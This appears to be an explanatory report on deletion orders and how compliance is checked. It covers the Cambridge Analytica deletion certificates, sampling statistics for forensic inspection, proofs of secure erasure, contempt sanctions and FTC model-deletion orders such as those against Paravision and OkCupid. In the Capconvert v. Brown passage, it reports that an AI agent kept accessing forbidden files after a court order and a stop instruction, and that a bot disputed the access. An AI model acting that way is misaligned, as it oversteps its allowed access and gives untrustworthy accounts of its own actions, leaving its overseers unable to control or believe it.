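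Much of the early history comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which sued Facebook for misleading investors about the affair. The SEC announced that Facebook had settled without admitting or denying the allegations. In its complaint, the SEC (2019) alleged that a Facebook employee contacted Kogan and Cambridge Analytica on December 11, 2015, the day *The Guardian* reported on their work. Within days, both confirmed that Kogan had given the firm personality scores derived from Facebook data. The employee told both to delete the scores and Kogan to delete everything his app had collected. Cambridge Analytica later replied that it had deleted the data Kogan had given it.

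In a letter to US state attorneys general, Facebook (2018) described a broader demand. Kogan and GSR had to explain what data they had collected, how they had used it and who had received it. They and the recipients also had to account for all of it and "irretrievably delete" it.

In June 2016, as part of a settlement with Facebook, Kogan signed a certification that he had deleted all the data. He also disclosed that, besides scores, he had given Cambridge Analytica names, birthdays, locations and some page "likes" for about 30 million Americans. According to the SEC, this disclosure contradicted what both he and the firm had told Facebook six months earlier. Facebook now had good reason to distrust the firm's first assurance, but it did not get a certification from Cambridge Analytica about the underlying data until April 2017.

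Alexander Nix, who ran Cambridge Analytica, signed that certificate on or around April 3 on behalf of its British parent, SCL. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), quotes it as stating that all the app's data received from Kogan or GSR had been "accounted for and permanently deleted and destroyed from both active and redundant storage".

No official account appears to describe Facebook inspecting the firm's systems before it accepted these assurances. Since July 2014, Facebook's rules had let it audit apps and demand proof of compliance. The rules clearly allowed it to check Kogan's app, but less clearly to search one of his customers.

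Facebook also had warning signs. According to the SEC, some of Facebook's advertising staff knew between August and November 2016 that Cambridge Analytica was naming advertising audiences after personality traits. The names were a good reason to ask whether the firm had kept Kogan's data, though they did not prove it, because the firm could have got those traits from another survey.

Facebook said in its written answers to a US Senate committee, *Questions for the Record* (2018), that the certificates covered derivatives as well as the data itself. It was still trying to verify the certificates with a forensic audit. By then the ICO had the only known copy of Cambridge Analytica's systems, and it had earlier asked Facebook to pause some of its audit work until investigators had gathered their evidence.

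### What the UK investigation found

The ICO searched Cambridge Analytica's premises overnight on March 23, 2018, after the firm missed a deadline to give it access. The ICO's *Investigation into data analytics for political purposes update* says that investigators seized servers that the firm had disconnected from its systems. The kind of on-site inspection the firm had originally suggested would have missed these servers, and an independent examiner who carried it out could have written an honest report without knowing they existed.

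In the same update, the ICO said it held combined datasets that it believed included Facebook data or material derived from it. Copies also seemed to have reached other people and systems. The ICO wrote that this "potentially brings into question the accuracy of the deletion certificates".

The ICO's *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (November 2018) found that Cambridge Analytica had been too slow to delete some of the Facebook data, even though the firm had said all of it was gone. Employees confirmed that they had tried at various points to delete it, most recently just after the ICO announced its investigation. The ICO opened its formal investigation in May 2017, so staff were apparently still deleting data after Nix had certified that it was all gone. Employees also said that some models built from the data might never have been deleted.

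The ICO's final letter, in October 2020, explains how this could happen. Emails and interviews suggested that staff had searched the servers for keywords in early 2016 and deleted what they found. Around the time Nix signed, they ran scripts that deleted more data from linked databases, backup files and rented Amazon storage. One of those databases was called "kogan_import". The letter does not explain why it was still there a year after the keyword search. Perhaps staff had searched only file names and had not looked inside the database software.

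The firm had also merged Kogan's data into a larger database of American voters. It then used machine learning to calculate further scores, such as political leanings, for everyone in that database. Deleting the files Kogan had sent would not have removed these scores.

Other copies were stored where no script could reach them. The ICO found data in several people's Gmail accounts, and evidence that Kogan's data had gone to two universities and to Eunoia Technologies, a company owned by former Cambridge Analytica employee Christopher Wylie. Investigators could not always tell whether the data they found had come from Kogan's app.

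In its reports, the ICO does not call Nix's certificate a lie. There is strong evidence that it was wrong, at least about the date by which the firm had deleted everything. It is less clear that he knew this, because the firm kept poor records and its staff were emailing each other to find out whether they had deleted the data.

The ICO fined Facebook £500,000 in October 2018, the most the law then allowed. Most of the case was about how Facebook had let apps collect data, but the ICO also found that Facebook had not done enough after December 2015 to ensure that those holding the data deleted it (DataIQ, *ICO confirms maximum £500,000 fine for Facebook*). Facebook appealed, then dropped the appeal under an agreement with the ICO and paid the fine (ICO, 2019).

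The ICO also used certificates, requiring the people it had contacted to certify that they had deleted their copies. It had stronger assurance for the equipment it had seized, because its staff made sure, where necessary, that data and models were safely destroyed before returning anything to the firm's administrators.

### What a useful certificate contains

Nix's certificate described the data in general terms and stated that it had been deleted, which gave Facebook almost nothing to check. The table lists the details that would have made the certificate useful, based on what the ICO later found.

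| Item | What the April 2017 certificate could have included |
|---|---|
| Target list | The files Kogan had sent, with their hashes; the databases that staff had loaded them into; and the scores and models made from them |
| Systems searched | Servers, linked databases, backups and Amazon storage, and whether anyone had searched personal email accounts |
| Method | The keywords used in 2016 and the scripts used in 2017 |
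| Dates | When staff ran each search and each deletion |
| Exceptions | Any models the firm had kept, and any systems that staff could not search |
| Remaining copies | Backups that had not yet expired, and everyone outside the firm who had received the data |
| Basis of knowledge | Who did the work, what they told Nix and what he had checked himself |

The target list needs the names of database tables and the number of records in each, as well as file hashes. Once staff load a file into a database, its contents are mixed with other records and nothing in the database matches the file's hash.

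With a certificate like this, Facebook could have requested the 2016 keywords and asked why they had missed "kogan_import". If the entry for personal email had been blank, it could have insisted on a search. The signer benefits too, because filling in the table requires asking the engineers questions that everyone can skip with a one-sentence certificate.

Requiring a detailed certificate doesn't stop a dishonest signer from lying, but it makes lying riskier. If an executive swears that "all data" is gone and a copy turns up, the false statement may have been an honest mistake. It is much harder to explain swearing that engineers searched the backups on March 30 when nobody did. A list of the company's systems would also help a hacker, so the company may reasonably ask to file it under seal.

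### Why a clean search does not prove absence

Suppose an inspector wants to check a certificate by opening stored files, or "objects", at random. If a share *p* of them still hold the data, the chance that *n* random checks all miss is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 1%, 299 checks bring this chance just below 5%. The inspector therefore has a 95% chance of finding at least one remaining copy, and the size of the store hardly matters as long as it is large. But the number of checks rises quickly when fewer copies remain. These figures are for a store of one million objects, with no object checked twice:

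| Objects that still hold the data | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10,000 (1%) | 299 |
| 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 100 | About 29,500 |
| 10 | About 259,000 |
| 1 | 950,000 |

If only one copy is left, the inspector has to open 95% of the store to have a 95% chance of finding it. With 299 checks, the chance is 0.03%. Even one copy can matter, since a single file can hold the profiles of 30 million people.

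If 299 checks find no trace of the data, an inspector can say with 95% confidence that less than 1% of the objects hold it. In a store of a million objects, thousands could still hold a copy. The checks are therefore decent evidence that a deletion program worked, but they do very little to show that nobody kept a copy.

These numbers also hold only if the inspector recognizes the data every time. If the inspector fails to recognize half the copies checked, for example because staff have edited them, the inspection needs 598 checks instead of 299. The inspector also has to draw the sample from a complete list of objects. Random checks of Cambridge Analytica's servers would never have found a copy in someone's Gmail account.

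Sampling is often unnecessary for finding exact copies, because a computer can compare the hash of every object with the target list. Sampling is more useful when a person must do each check, such as deciding whether a spreadsheet of scores came from the forbidden data.

Targeted searching works better than random sampling when the inspector has a good idea where copies are likely to be. Suppose one copy remains among the million objects, and there is a 60% chance that it is in 2,000 files belonging to three engineers who worked on the project. Checking those files has a 60% chance of finding it, compared with 0.2% for 2,000 files chosen at random. Logs, old emails and interviews with staff are valuable mainly because they help the inspector guess where to look.

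Random sampling works better than a targeted search for problems that could be anywhere, such as a deletion program that skipped one file in every hundred. It is also harder to prepare for if the inspector chooses the sample after the company says it has finished. A sensible inspector would search the likely places thoroughly and then sample the rest.

### Proofs of deletion

Computer scientists have tried to replace the signer's word with a test that a device can pass only if it has erased its memory. They call this a proof of secure erasure. In the simplest version, the inspector's computer sends the device enough random data to fill all its writable memory. After receiving all of it, the device has to send it back.

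A device that secretly kept some old data would not have room for all the new data. The new data is random and cannot be compressed, so the device would have to guess whatever it could not store. If it kept just 16 bytes of old data, it would have to guess 128 bits, and its chance of getting them all right would be one in 2^128, which is effectively zero.

*Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) defines the goal as a requirement that, at some moment in every successful run, the device and the inspector's computer hold the same data, which must be as large as the device's writable memory. The inspector therefore has to know how much memory the device has, and a hidden second disk would defeat the test.

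A device can also keep its old data and still pass the test if it can send the random data to another computer and get the answers from it. Most designs therefore assume that the device is cut off from any network during the test. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, developed three versions that they proved secure under a weaker assumption, that communication with the other computer is relatively slow. A device that relies on the other computer then can't answer quickly enough.

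Neither approach protects against copies made beforehand. If an engineer copies the data to another machine on Monday and the original device passes the test on Tuesday, the proof is valid but the data still exists. The test also erases everything else on the device, so a company would first have to move out whatever it was allowed to keep, and could easily move the forbidden data too.

The simplest version is also slow for large amounts of data. The ICO was examining 700 terabytes of material in its investigation, and sending that much random data over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 65 days. Some later designs avoid the transfer by having the device generate the filler itself from a short message, using a calculation that needs the whole memory.

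Another approach adds proof to cryptographic erasure. A tamper-resistant chip creates the encryption key, never releases it, and signs a statement when it destroys the key. This also makes any existing encrypted copies unreadable, but the scheme works only if nobody saved a decrypted copy. That is hard to ensure for an AI model, because the computer has to decrypt the weights to run it. The company would need to have kept the weights inside protected hardware from the start, and most deletion orders concern data and models that people have already used without such protection.

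Only quantum encryption uses the laws of physics to rule out some earlier copying. The sender stores part of an encrypted message in quantum states, which nobody can copy perfectly without knowing how the sender prepared them. To delete the message, the recipient measures the states in a way that destroys the information, and the results are the certificate. After that, even someone who obtains the key can't read the message. But the guarantee holds only if the recipient did not have the key before deleting, because anyone who had already decrypted the message could have saved it as an ordinary file. The method therefore wouldn't help with a company that has already trained a model on the data.

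## What happens when a party does not comply

A party that misses a deadline to delete data, or signs a false certificate of deletion, has usually disobeyed an order. What happens next depends on who issued the order. A judge can enforce an injunction directly by holding the party in contempt of court. When a company violates one of the FTC's own orders, the government has to sue for a penalty.

### Civil contempt

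Judges use civil contempt to make a party obey an order, or to compensate the other side for the disobedience. The other side usually starts the process by filing a motion. The judge may then issue an order to show cause, requiring the party to explain why it should not be held in contempt.

An unclear order is hard to enforce through civil contempt. In *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019), the Supreme Court said that civil contempt is inappropriate if there is a "fair ground of doubt" about whether the order barred the conduct. Ring, for example, could have argued that the undefined phrase "technically infeasible" made its order unclear.

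The other side must also prove the breach with "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases but a lower one than in criminal cases. K&L Gates' *Am. Serv. Mktg., Corp. v. Bushnell* (2009) summarizes a Louisiana case in which a company accused its opponent of running wiping software hours before he had to produce his computer. The judge had ordered him to preserve and return certain files, but refused to find contempt without further evidence that he had deliberately deleted them. A party can therefore benefit from wiping a drive thoroughly, because the wiping also destroys the proof of what was on it.

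Midpage's *Hidden Empire Holdings, LLC v. Darrick Angelone* (2024), a summary of a California ruling, cites a 1993 appeals court decision that there is no good-faith exception to obeying a court order. But in federal courts on the West Coast, a party that took all reasonable steps is not in contempt for a technical or accidental breach. In Lauri Valjakka's lawsuit against Netflix, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said that the breach must be more than "a few technical violations" and that "substantial compliance" is a defense. A company that searched its backups properly but missed one file would have a good argument, unlike one that never looked at its backups.

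Some leftover copies are almost unavoidable. In a U.S. District Court case involving the veterinary supplier Covetrus, the defendant's iPhone made temporary "print preview" files when the defendant printed screenshots for the court. Covetrus asked the judge to let a forensic examiner image the phone and purge the company's files from the phone and the defendant's email.

In June 2026 a Delaware judge explained that a judgment against a corporation also binds its directors, officers and employees, according to Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Imposes Contempt Penalties for Non Compliance with Injunction* (2026). An engineer who knows about a deletion order and secretly keeps a copy of the data or model could therefore be in contempt too.

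The main sanctions are fines that grow until the party complies, payment of the other side's costs and, in extreme cases, jail. The amounts vary enormously:

- A former Sherwin-Williams employee who posted alleged company secrets online had to pay $25 for each day he was in violation, and lost his appeal, according to HCAMag's *Sherwin-Williams wins contempt case after ex-employee posts alleged secrets online*. That is $9,125 a year, which would not worry a company with a valuable model.
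- Trade Secrets Law's *California Federal Court Hammers Defendant for Destroying Evidence in Trade Secret Rift* (2012) describes a $73,000 award. It covered the cost of investigating the violations, bringing the contempt motion and hiring a forensic firm.
- In June 2025 a federal judge ordered a defendant, Charles Johnson, to identify every source he had searched for evidence and every document he was withholding. If he failed to comply, marshals would arrest him and hold him until he did, according to the order that Midpage (2025) reproduces.

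A judge who wants to punish a party for past disobedience, rather than make it comply or compensate the other side, generally has to use criminal contempt, which requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

A compensatory sanction can also fail if the plaintiff does not show harm. In July 2026 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out a contempt sanction against a Dutch software company's lawyer because the plaintiff had not shown harm from the disobedience, Mealey's reported in *4th Circuit Again Affirms Injunction In Trademark Row, Vacates Attorney Sanction* (2026). This requirement is a problem for deletion orders because a company that keeps a forbidden file but has not yet used it has broken the order, yet the owner may struggle to show any loss.

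A party that thinks an order is wrong still has to obey it unless a court suspends it. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney issued an injunction requiring the AI company Perplexity to destroy all the data that its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) had obtained from Amazon. Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction while it considered the case, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). In August the appeals court threw out the injunction, but Perplexity could not have recovered the data if it had already deleted it.

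### Breach of an FTC order

The current maximum civil penalty for violating a final FTC order is $53,088 per violation, according to the federal regulation *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (eCFR, 2025). Agencies normally raise such limits every year for inflation, but another agency kept its 2025 levels because the government had no consumer price figure for October 2025, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2026).

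The Department of Justice normally brings the lawsuit. The FTC has to notify the department first, and can sue in its own name if the department doesn't act within 45 days. The court then decides how much of the maximum penalty to impose.

If a company fails to comply with the order, each day counts as a separate violation. A company that kept one model for 100 days past its deletion deadline would face a maximum penalty of about $5.3 million. If the model were worth $50 million, the maximum penalty would not reach that value for more than two and a half years. A company might risk the penalty to keep the model, but the court can also order the company to destroy it.

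Frankfurt Kurnit's *What Can You Buy for $51,744* explains that the FTC can't normally get civil penalties for a first unfair or deceptive practice, but can seek them from a company that violates a consent order. This is one reason a consent order matters even if it includes no fine.

The orders against Ring and Amazon's Alexa came from federal courts, so the FTC can ask those courts to hold the companies in contempt if they disobey. Contempt sanctions have no fixed maximum per violation. In May 2026, at the FTC's request, a federal judge ordered the payment processor Cliq and its operators to pay $6.5 million for violating a 2015 court order, according to spoiledlunch's *Federal Court Holds Payment Processor Cliq in Contempt for Violating FTC Order* (2026). The 2015 order concerned consumer fraud rather than deletion, but the case shows that the FTC can enforce an order more than a decade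 after it was issued.

### *Capconvert v. Brown*

Capconvert, a search marketing agency, sued its former employee Benjamin Brown and his new company, Signyl, in a California federal court in 2026. It alleged that Brown secretly started building Signyl while he still worked for Capconvert, and used the agency's confidential information to develop machine learning models.

The court issued a temporary restraining order that barred the defendants from "interacting with, using, disclosing, or making available" Capconvert's information. The same ban applied to any bots or AI agents that had been "developed, trained, or prompted" using that information or with reference to it. If Brown had already used Capconvert's files to build or instruct an agent, he therefore had to stop using the agent altogether, not just keep it away from the files.

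On May 26 the court granted a longer preliminary injunction. By then the evidence included what appeared to be a prompt to an AI agent, which the law professor Rebecca Tushnet quotes in *a bot maybe accessed a former employer's trade secrets*. The prompt described a ban on opening Capconvert's files as "the most important rule you have". According to the prompt, breaking that rule in February had "nearly destroyed Ben's career". Another bot allegedly disputed that any such access had happened. An agent's account of its own past actions is poor evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible confession or denial without any record of what happened. The access logs for the files would be much better evidence.

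Capconvert then asked for a contempt finding. Its expert said that the AI assistants used to develop Signyl's models still had access to Capconvert's information after the restraining order. Brown admitted that the agents had continued to use it. According to Faegre Drinker's *Defendants' AI Agent's Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026), he said in his defense that he had told the agent to "Stop working" and "DISABLE ALL CRONS" (its scheduled jobs). He blamed the later activity on a "background process remaining alive" and called what it left behind "residual self-audit artifacts".

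On July 28 a magistrate judge found that the defendants had violated the order. The judge said Brown's distinction between the agent's actions and his own "rings hollow", because Brown was responsible for not using any agent that had previously used Capconvert's data. Brown also argued that he was "merely a lay person". The judge replied that it was "self-evidently problematic" to offer a technical defense while admitting to having no technical expertise, and noted that nothing suggested Brown had asked an expert to check his plan.

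This seems right, even if Brown sincerely expected the agent to stop. He relied on the agent to shut itself down, when an administrator could have ended the process, disabled the scheduled jobs from outside, revoked the agent's passwords and checked the logs the next day. None of those steps would have required deleting evidence.

The restraining order also required a forensic examination of Brown's devices, and Capconvert said the defendants had resisted examination of one of them. The judge ordered the defendants to show cause why they should not be held in contempt for this. No contempt decision appears to have been publicly reported since, so the consequences of the violations for Brown are not yet clear.

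A magistrate judge in Kansas has since taken a similar approach to AI agents, ruling on December 2, 2026, that giving an agent access to confidential files was enough to violate a court order. Alan Tillman, who was representing himself in a trademark suit brought by Airbnb, had given an agent on his computer access to the company's files. The order required him first to certify in writing that the AI tool met certain conditions on deletion, access and security. Tillman argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files stayed on his own drive, according to *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026).

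The Ninth Circuit's ruling for Perplexity also focused on the person giving the instructions. When someone sends a Perplexity agent to Amazon's website, it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The case concerned a computer hacking law rather than contempt, but it offers little support to a user who hopes to blame the agent.

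### Hidden copies and a supposed redesign

Few public court cases involve a forensic examiner finding data that someone had sworn was gone. Cambridge Analytica's certificate is one of the clearest examples of a false assurance, but before any investigator searched the firm's offices, newspapers were already reporting that copies of the data still existed. The closest court cases mostly involve orders to hand over devices or files.

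Teledyne Technologies fired Raj Shekar, a marketing and sales manager, and then sued him over alleged trade secret theft. A court ordered him to turn over all his electronic devices for inspection. According to Epstein's *7th Circuit Shows Zero Tolerance for Dishonesty or Disrespect*, he produced a hard drive that the court called a "fake" because it was "totally blank" and looked "fresh from the electronics store". The judge held him in civil contempt. CloudNine reports that he could end the contempt by producing his home computer, among other things. He didn't comply, so the judge entered a default judgment, and he lost without a trial.

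A 2019 North Carolina case involved Robert Greer, a chemist who copied almost 4,000 formulas from his work laptop before leaving Ennis-Flint, which makes road marking materials. Forensic analysis showed that he still had copies when the court ordered him to preserve and hand over his devices, and that he had deleted files from his cloud account and run wiping tools several times. Confronted with this evidence, he admitted destroying files. The judge granted a preliminary injunction but postponed a decision on sanctions (Grimes, 2019, *Court Orders Injunction against Alleged Trade Secret Thief Who Destroyed Electronic Evidence*).

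The outcome was very different from that in *Bushnell*, probably because there was other evidence of what Greer had taken. Wiping a personal laptop doesn't remove the traces that copying left on a company laptop the employer already has back.

In the most expensive recent example, engineers who left Motorola for its rival Hytera took more than 10,000 technical documents, including source code for two-way radios. More than 1,600 were still in Hytera's databases when the case went to trial over ten years later. After the jury found for Motorola, the judge refused to ban sales of Hytera's radios, partly because a worldwide ban could cause difficulties during the pandemic. Instead, he ordered Hytera to pay $80.32 for each radio and $378.16 for each repeater, a device that extends a radio's range.

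In October 2021, two months before the judge set those rates, Hytera had launched a new series of radios that it said it had redesigned "from the ground up". It paid no royalties on them. After a week-long hearing, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois found in *Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd* (2025) that the new radios were "substantially the same product". The court held Hytera in contempt and ordered it to pay $59.3 million in royalties and $11.2 million in interest. The ruling came almost four years after the new radios went on sale.

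The judge had let Hytera keep using the secrets in products on which it paid the royalty, rather than ordering deletion. But an AI developer could make the same argument by fine-tuning a forbidden model, renaming it and calling it a redesign. The wording of the order would matter a great deal. Motorola had asked for royalties on anything developed "in whole or in part" with its secrets, but the final order covered a list of product model numbers. Motorola therefore had to prove that the new radios were essentially the old ones.

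### How breaches come to light

Forensic review is the most direct check, but the plaintiff needs access to the defendant's devices. In *Illinois Central Railroad Company v. Belcher* (Justia), a judge ordered the defendant to swear that he had returned all the railroad's property and kept none, and to submit devices for forensic review. Combining the two is good because an examiner can test the sworn statement. Other judges refuse such broad access. The biotech company Trilobio won injunctions against its former finance chief, but the court would not order "full disk forensic imaging" of all his accounts and devices because of privacy concerns, according to The Global Legal Post's *Biotech start-up Trilobio wins injunctions against former CFO*.

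Later litigation can force a company to disclose records, as when new logs in *Brown v. Google* revealed further violations. But litigation is slow and depends partly on the company searching its own systems honestly. Regulators can be quicker, because some can demand sworn reports or search a company's offices, as the UK's ICO did at Cambridge Analytica. A private plaintiff can complain to a regulator but usually can't make it investigate.

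If the plaintiff has no access, the best source is usually a whistleblower. Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee, told newspapers in March 2018 how the firm had used Facebook data, and the ICO's search followed within days. A whistleblower can identify which server to examine, which may persuade a judge to allow a search that would otherwise seem too speculative. Relying on a whistleblower works better against a company with many engineers than against one person acting alone.

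Customers, suppliers and competitors can also notice when someone uses or sells the data. Motorola could see Hytera's new radios because Hytera was selling them. According to Daily Journal's *Judge blocks expert from selling Lenovo's confidential files* (2026), in September 2026 a judge barred an expert witness from selling more than 3,500 confidential Lenovo files obtained for a lawsuit, but found too little evidence for sanctions.

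None of this is much help against someone who secretly keeps a copy on a drive at home. A plaintiff worried about that should ask for device inspections when the judge is writing the order, because they will be harder to justify later without evidence of a breach.

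## The US Federal Trade Commission's deletion orders since 2019

On July 24, 2019, the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook but, as Wilf-Townsend recounts, did not try to make the company give up technology it had derived from improperly used data. The same day, the FTC accepted settlements over the Cambridge Analytica affair with Alexander Nix, who had run the firm, and Aleksandr Kogan, who had collected the data. Both agreed to destroy the Facebook data and the algorithms derived from it.

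Rohit Chopra, a commissioner who dissented in the Facebook case, later called the FTC's shift to ordering the deletion of models "an important course correction". Several more such orders followed. Under new leadership since 2025, the FTC has moved away from model deletion orders, although it still orders companies to delete data they do not need.

### The main orders

| Order | Data concerned | Did models have to go? | Notable terms |
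|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, November 2019 | Facebook data from Kogan's app | Yes, with anything else that came from the data | Ten days to delete, and ten to give the FTC a sworn list of recipients |
| Nix and Kogan, two settlements accepted in July 2019 | The same data | Yes | Bind each man personally |
| Everalbum, May 2021 | Photos and videos of users who asked to deactivate; face embeddings made without consent | Yes | 30 days for photos and videos, 90 for embeddings and models; three sworn statements |
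| Kurbo and WW (formerly Weight Watchers), March 2022 | Children's data from a weight-loss app | Yes, in nearly the same words as Everalbum's | A court order, so the FTC can ask for contempt |
| Ring, 2023 | Recordings from before March 2018 that staff had labelled | Yes, if Ring could identify them and deletion was feasible | Chief executive must explain under oath any model Ring keeps as infeasible to delete |
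| Alexa, 2023 | Data that users or parents asked to delete; children's long-inactive profiles | No | $25 million civil penalty |
| OkCupid, filed March 2026 | None | No | 20-year ban on misrepresenting privacy practices |
| Illuminate Education, June 2026 | Student data the company does not need | No such duty announced | 90 days to delete; outside security assessments for ten years |

The table and the counts below cover only a selection of the FTC's orders, and omit those against Edmodo, Rite Aid, X-Mode, Avast, Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla. At least one of the omitted orders probably covered models. Wilf-Townsend points out that the FTC used the phrase "model deletion" in its February 2024 press release about Avast.

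The FTC's ten-day deadline for Cambridge Analytica was the shortest in the table but probably made little difference. The company had filed for bankruptcy in 2018, according to the Benton Institute's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica*, and British investigators had already seized its servers. The orders against Nix and Kogan may have been more useful, because a person can still search an old laptop or email account after the company has collapsed. The Benton Institute's *FTC Grants Final Approval to Settlement with Former Cambridge Analytica CEO* reports that their final terms also covered work product that originated from the data.

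### Paravision's compliance report

The best public evidence of how a company responded to one of these orders comes from Everalbum, which renamed itself Paravision in September 2021. The order required a sworn compliance report after one year. The public normally has to request such reports under the Freedom of Information Act.

The World Privacy Forum, a research and advocacy group, had spent years asking the FTC to publish compliance reports, and in February 2021 it asked for Everalbum's. The FTC agreed in a letter of May 6, which the group's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case* (2021) quotes. The agency cited the group's comment and the "substantial public interest" in the requirement that Everalbum delete data. The FTC could still redact trade secrets and other confidential business information.

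Paravision's chief executive, Doug Aley, signed the company's compliance report under penalty of perjury on May 5, 2022, two days before the order's first anniversary. The order required the company to describe "in detail whether and how" it had complied with each part. The report addresses deletion in only one sentence: Paravision "timely submitted written statements to the Commission confirming it deleted the data" covered by three paragraphs of the order.

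That is decent evidence that the three statements exist and arrived on time. The deadlines, counted from May 7, 2021, were June 6 and August 5. Aley would have had little to gain by lying, since the FTC could check when it had received the statements.

But outsiders can learn almost nothing else from the sentence. Paravision did not disclose how many photos or models it had deleted, who had searched for them, or whether any backups had yet to expire. It did not mention copies that customers might hold. The compliance report also does not state whether the company kept anything under the order's exception for legal holds. The word "data" is odd too, since one of the three paragraphs was about models.

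Other parts of the report are much more detailed. Paravision spent more than a page on its AI principles and attached more than thirty signed forms in which people acknowledged receiving the order, but it did not attach the three deletion statements. The public can therefore see that the company's managers knew about the order, but not what they swore they had done about it. In its promise, the FTC mentioned only the compliance report, so anyone who wants the statements may have to file a request.

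Aley swore twice in the document that the technology Paravision sells "was not trained on any Covered Information collected through the Ever application". According to the report, the company trains only on public datasets, pictures of employees who have given written consent, and pictures bought from suppliers outside the United States and the European Economic Area. Those suppliers are contractually required to obtain consent.

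An investigator could test this claim fairly directly by asking for the training records of the product on sale in May 2022. It is also what a customer would most want to know. But the claim doesn't cover an old model stored unused on a server, or one that a customer installed before the order. It also doesn't rule out a new model distilled from the old one using public photos, though there is no evidence that Paravision made one.

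Paravision also claimed that its face recognition ranked among the best in the world in independent tests. If so, losing the models trained on Ever users' photos did not ruin the company. It had time to prepare, because it shut down the app in September 2020 and the FTC finalized the order only in May 2021. A company that had to destroy its only model within ninety days of an unexpected ruling might do much worse.

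Paravision's report contains one inconsequential mistake. The company wrote that it had closed the app on September 30, 2020, "approximately nine months" before the order, but the gap was just over seven months. A reader can catch this because both dates are in the document, whereas the sentence about deletion contains no date, number or name that a reader could check.

The FTC may know far more, because it received the three statements and can demand records on ten days' notice. Paravision promised to hand over records if they are "responsive and non-privileged". If the engineers who deleted the models reported to the company's lawyers, the company might withhold their account by arguing that it is confidential legal advice.

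### OkCupid and Clarifai

In September 2014, the chief executive of the AI company Clarifai emailed a founder of the dating site OkCupid to ask for photos. He had just realized that OkCupid "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data", according to court documents quoted in Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai.

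The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* alleges that OkCupid's owner, Humor Rainbow, gave Clarifai access to nearly three million users' photos, along with demographic and location information. Clarifai paid nothing for the data. The two companies signed no formal agreement and set no limits on how Clarifai could use the data, so OkCupid probably had no contractual right to demand it back. OkCupid's privacy policy did not allow the transfer.

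Humor Rainbow later told users who asked that any suggestion it had released their information to Clarifai was false. *The New York Times* reported on the matter in 2019, and the FTC began to investigate. The agency had to file a petition in May 2022, according to Biometric Update's *FTC order bars OkCupid from misleading users about biometric data sharing*, and did not announce a settlement until March 30, 2026.

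The settlement does not require anyone to delete data or models, according to the version of the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) filed for the judge's signature. The order binds Humor Rainbow and its sister company Match Group Americas. It forbids them to misrepresent how they collect, use, share or delete personal information, and requires them to keep records and file a compliance report after a year. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Millions of OkCupid photos fed into AI models prior to FTC intervention* wrongly describes Clarifai's deletion of the photos and models as "part of the settlement".

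Clarifai is not a party to the order, and the FTC did not accuse it of wrongdoing. The agency also did not ask for deletion in its complaint, where it requested an injunction against future violations and any other relief the court thought proper.

Clarifai said it deleted the material anyway. According to a document that Reuters saw, the company gave the FTC a certificate of deletion for the data on April 7. No one has publicly explained why it sent the certificate, and FTC staff may have asked for it separately. On April 16, Clarifai told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on the data and had not shared the data with anyone else.

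Clarifai's assurance that it deleted the models is weaker than its assurance about the photos, although the models were probably worth more. The assurance about the models reached the public through a politician's office, and Reuters does not describe it as sworn. Clarifai did not answer questions about how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. It said it had not shared the data, but that does not rule out its having licensed the models. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* points out that nobody outside the company knows whether versions survive elsewhere.

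Clarifai had the photos for more than eleven and a half years between the transfer and the certificate, though it may have stopped using the models much earlier. Face recognition improved so much over that period that a model from 2014 would have had little commercial value in 2026, so the company would have lost almost nothing by deleting it. Deletion still protects users against a future leak of their pictures, but it comes far too late to take away any head start the photos gave Clarifai's early products.

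The delay also makes the claim about models harder to verify. An engineer would need training records going back to 2014 to know which models used the photos. Later models that reused parts of the early ones could be especially hard to trace. Clarifai has not published its method for identifying the models trained on the photos.

The FTC had few other ways to make the transfer costly. It cannot get a civil penalty for a first deception of this kind, and since the Supreme Court's *AMG* decision it cannot use this type of lawsuit to recover past gains. An order for Clarifai to delete would have required making it a defendant, or at least getting its agreement. But the FTC could have required OkCupid to ask Clarifai to delete and to report the answer under oath. It had made Cambridge Analytica name everyone who received its data, so a term about recipients would not have been new.

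Trahan called Clarifai's confirmation "a step in the right direction" but said the FTC should never have settled for less. FTC spokesperson Joe Simonson called the matter "a completely baseless issue manufactured by Democrats".

### The case for a narrower remedy

On the day the FTC announced the OkCupid settlement, Mark Meador, one of its two commissioners, spoke at a privacy conference in Washington. Hughes and Whitford (2026) quote him in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* as saying that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures". He added that all options were on the table but that "the remedy needs to actually solve the problem". Grande (2026), in *FTC's Meador Eyeing Platform Design In Kids' Safety Reviews*, instead emphasized his point that the agency could still impose more "extreme" remedies when necessary.

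Both reports are compatible with what he said, so the settlements are better evidence of a change than his wording. The OkCupid settlement is a strong example, because the FTC alleged that an AI company had improperly received millions of photos but did not require their deletion. *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026), by the law firm Venable, says the case was the agency's first privacy action under its general deception and unfairness powers since Andrew Ferguson became chair. It also notes that the order, unlike many earlier ones, requires no ongoing privacy compliance program.

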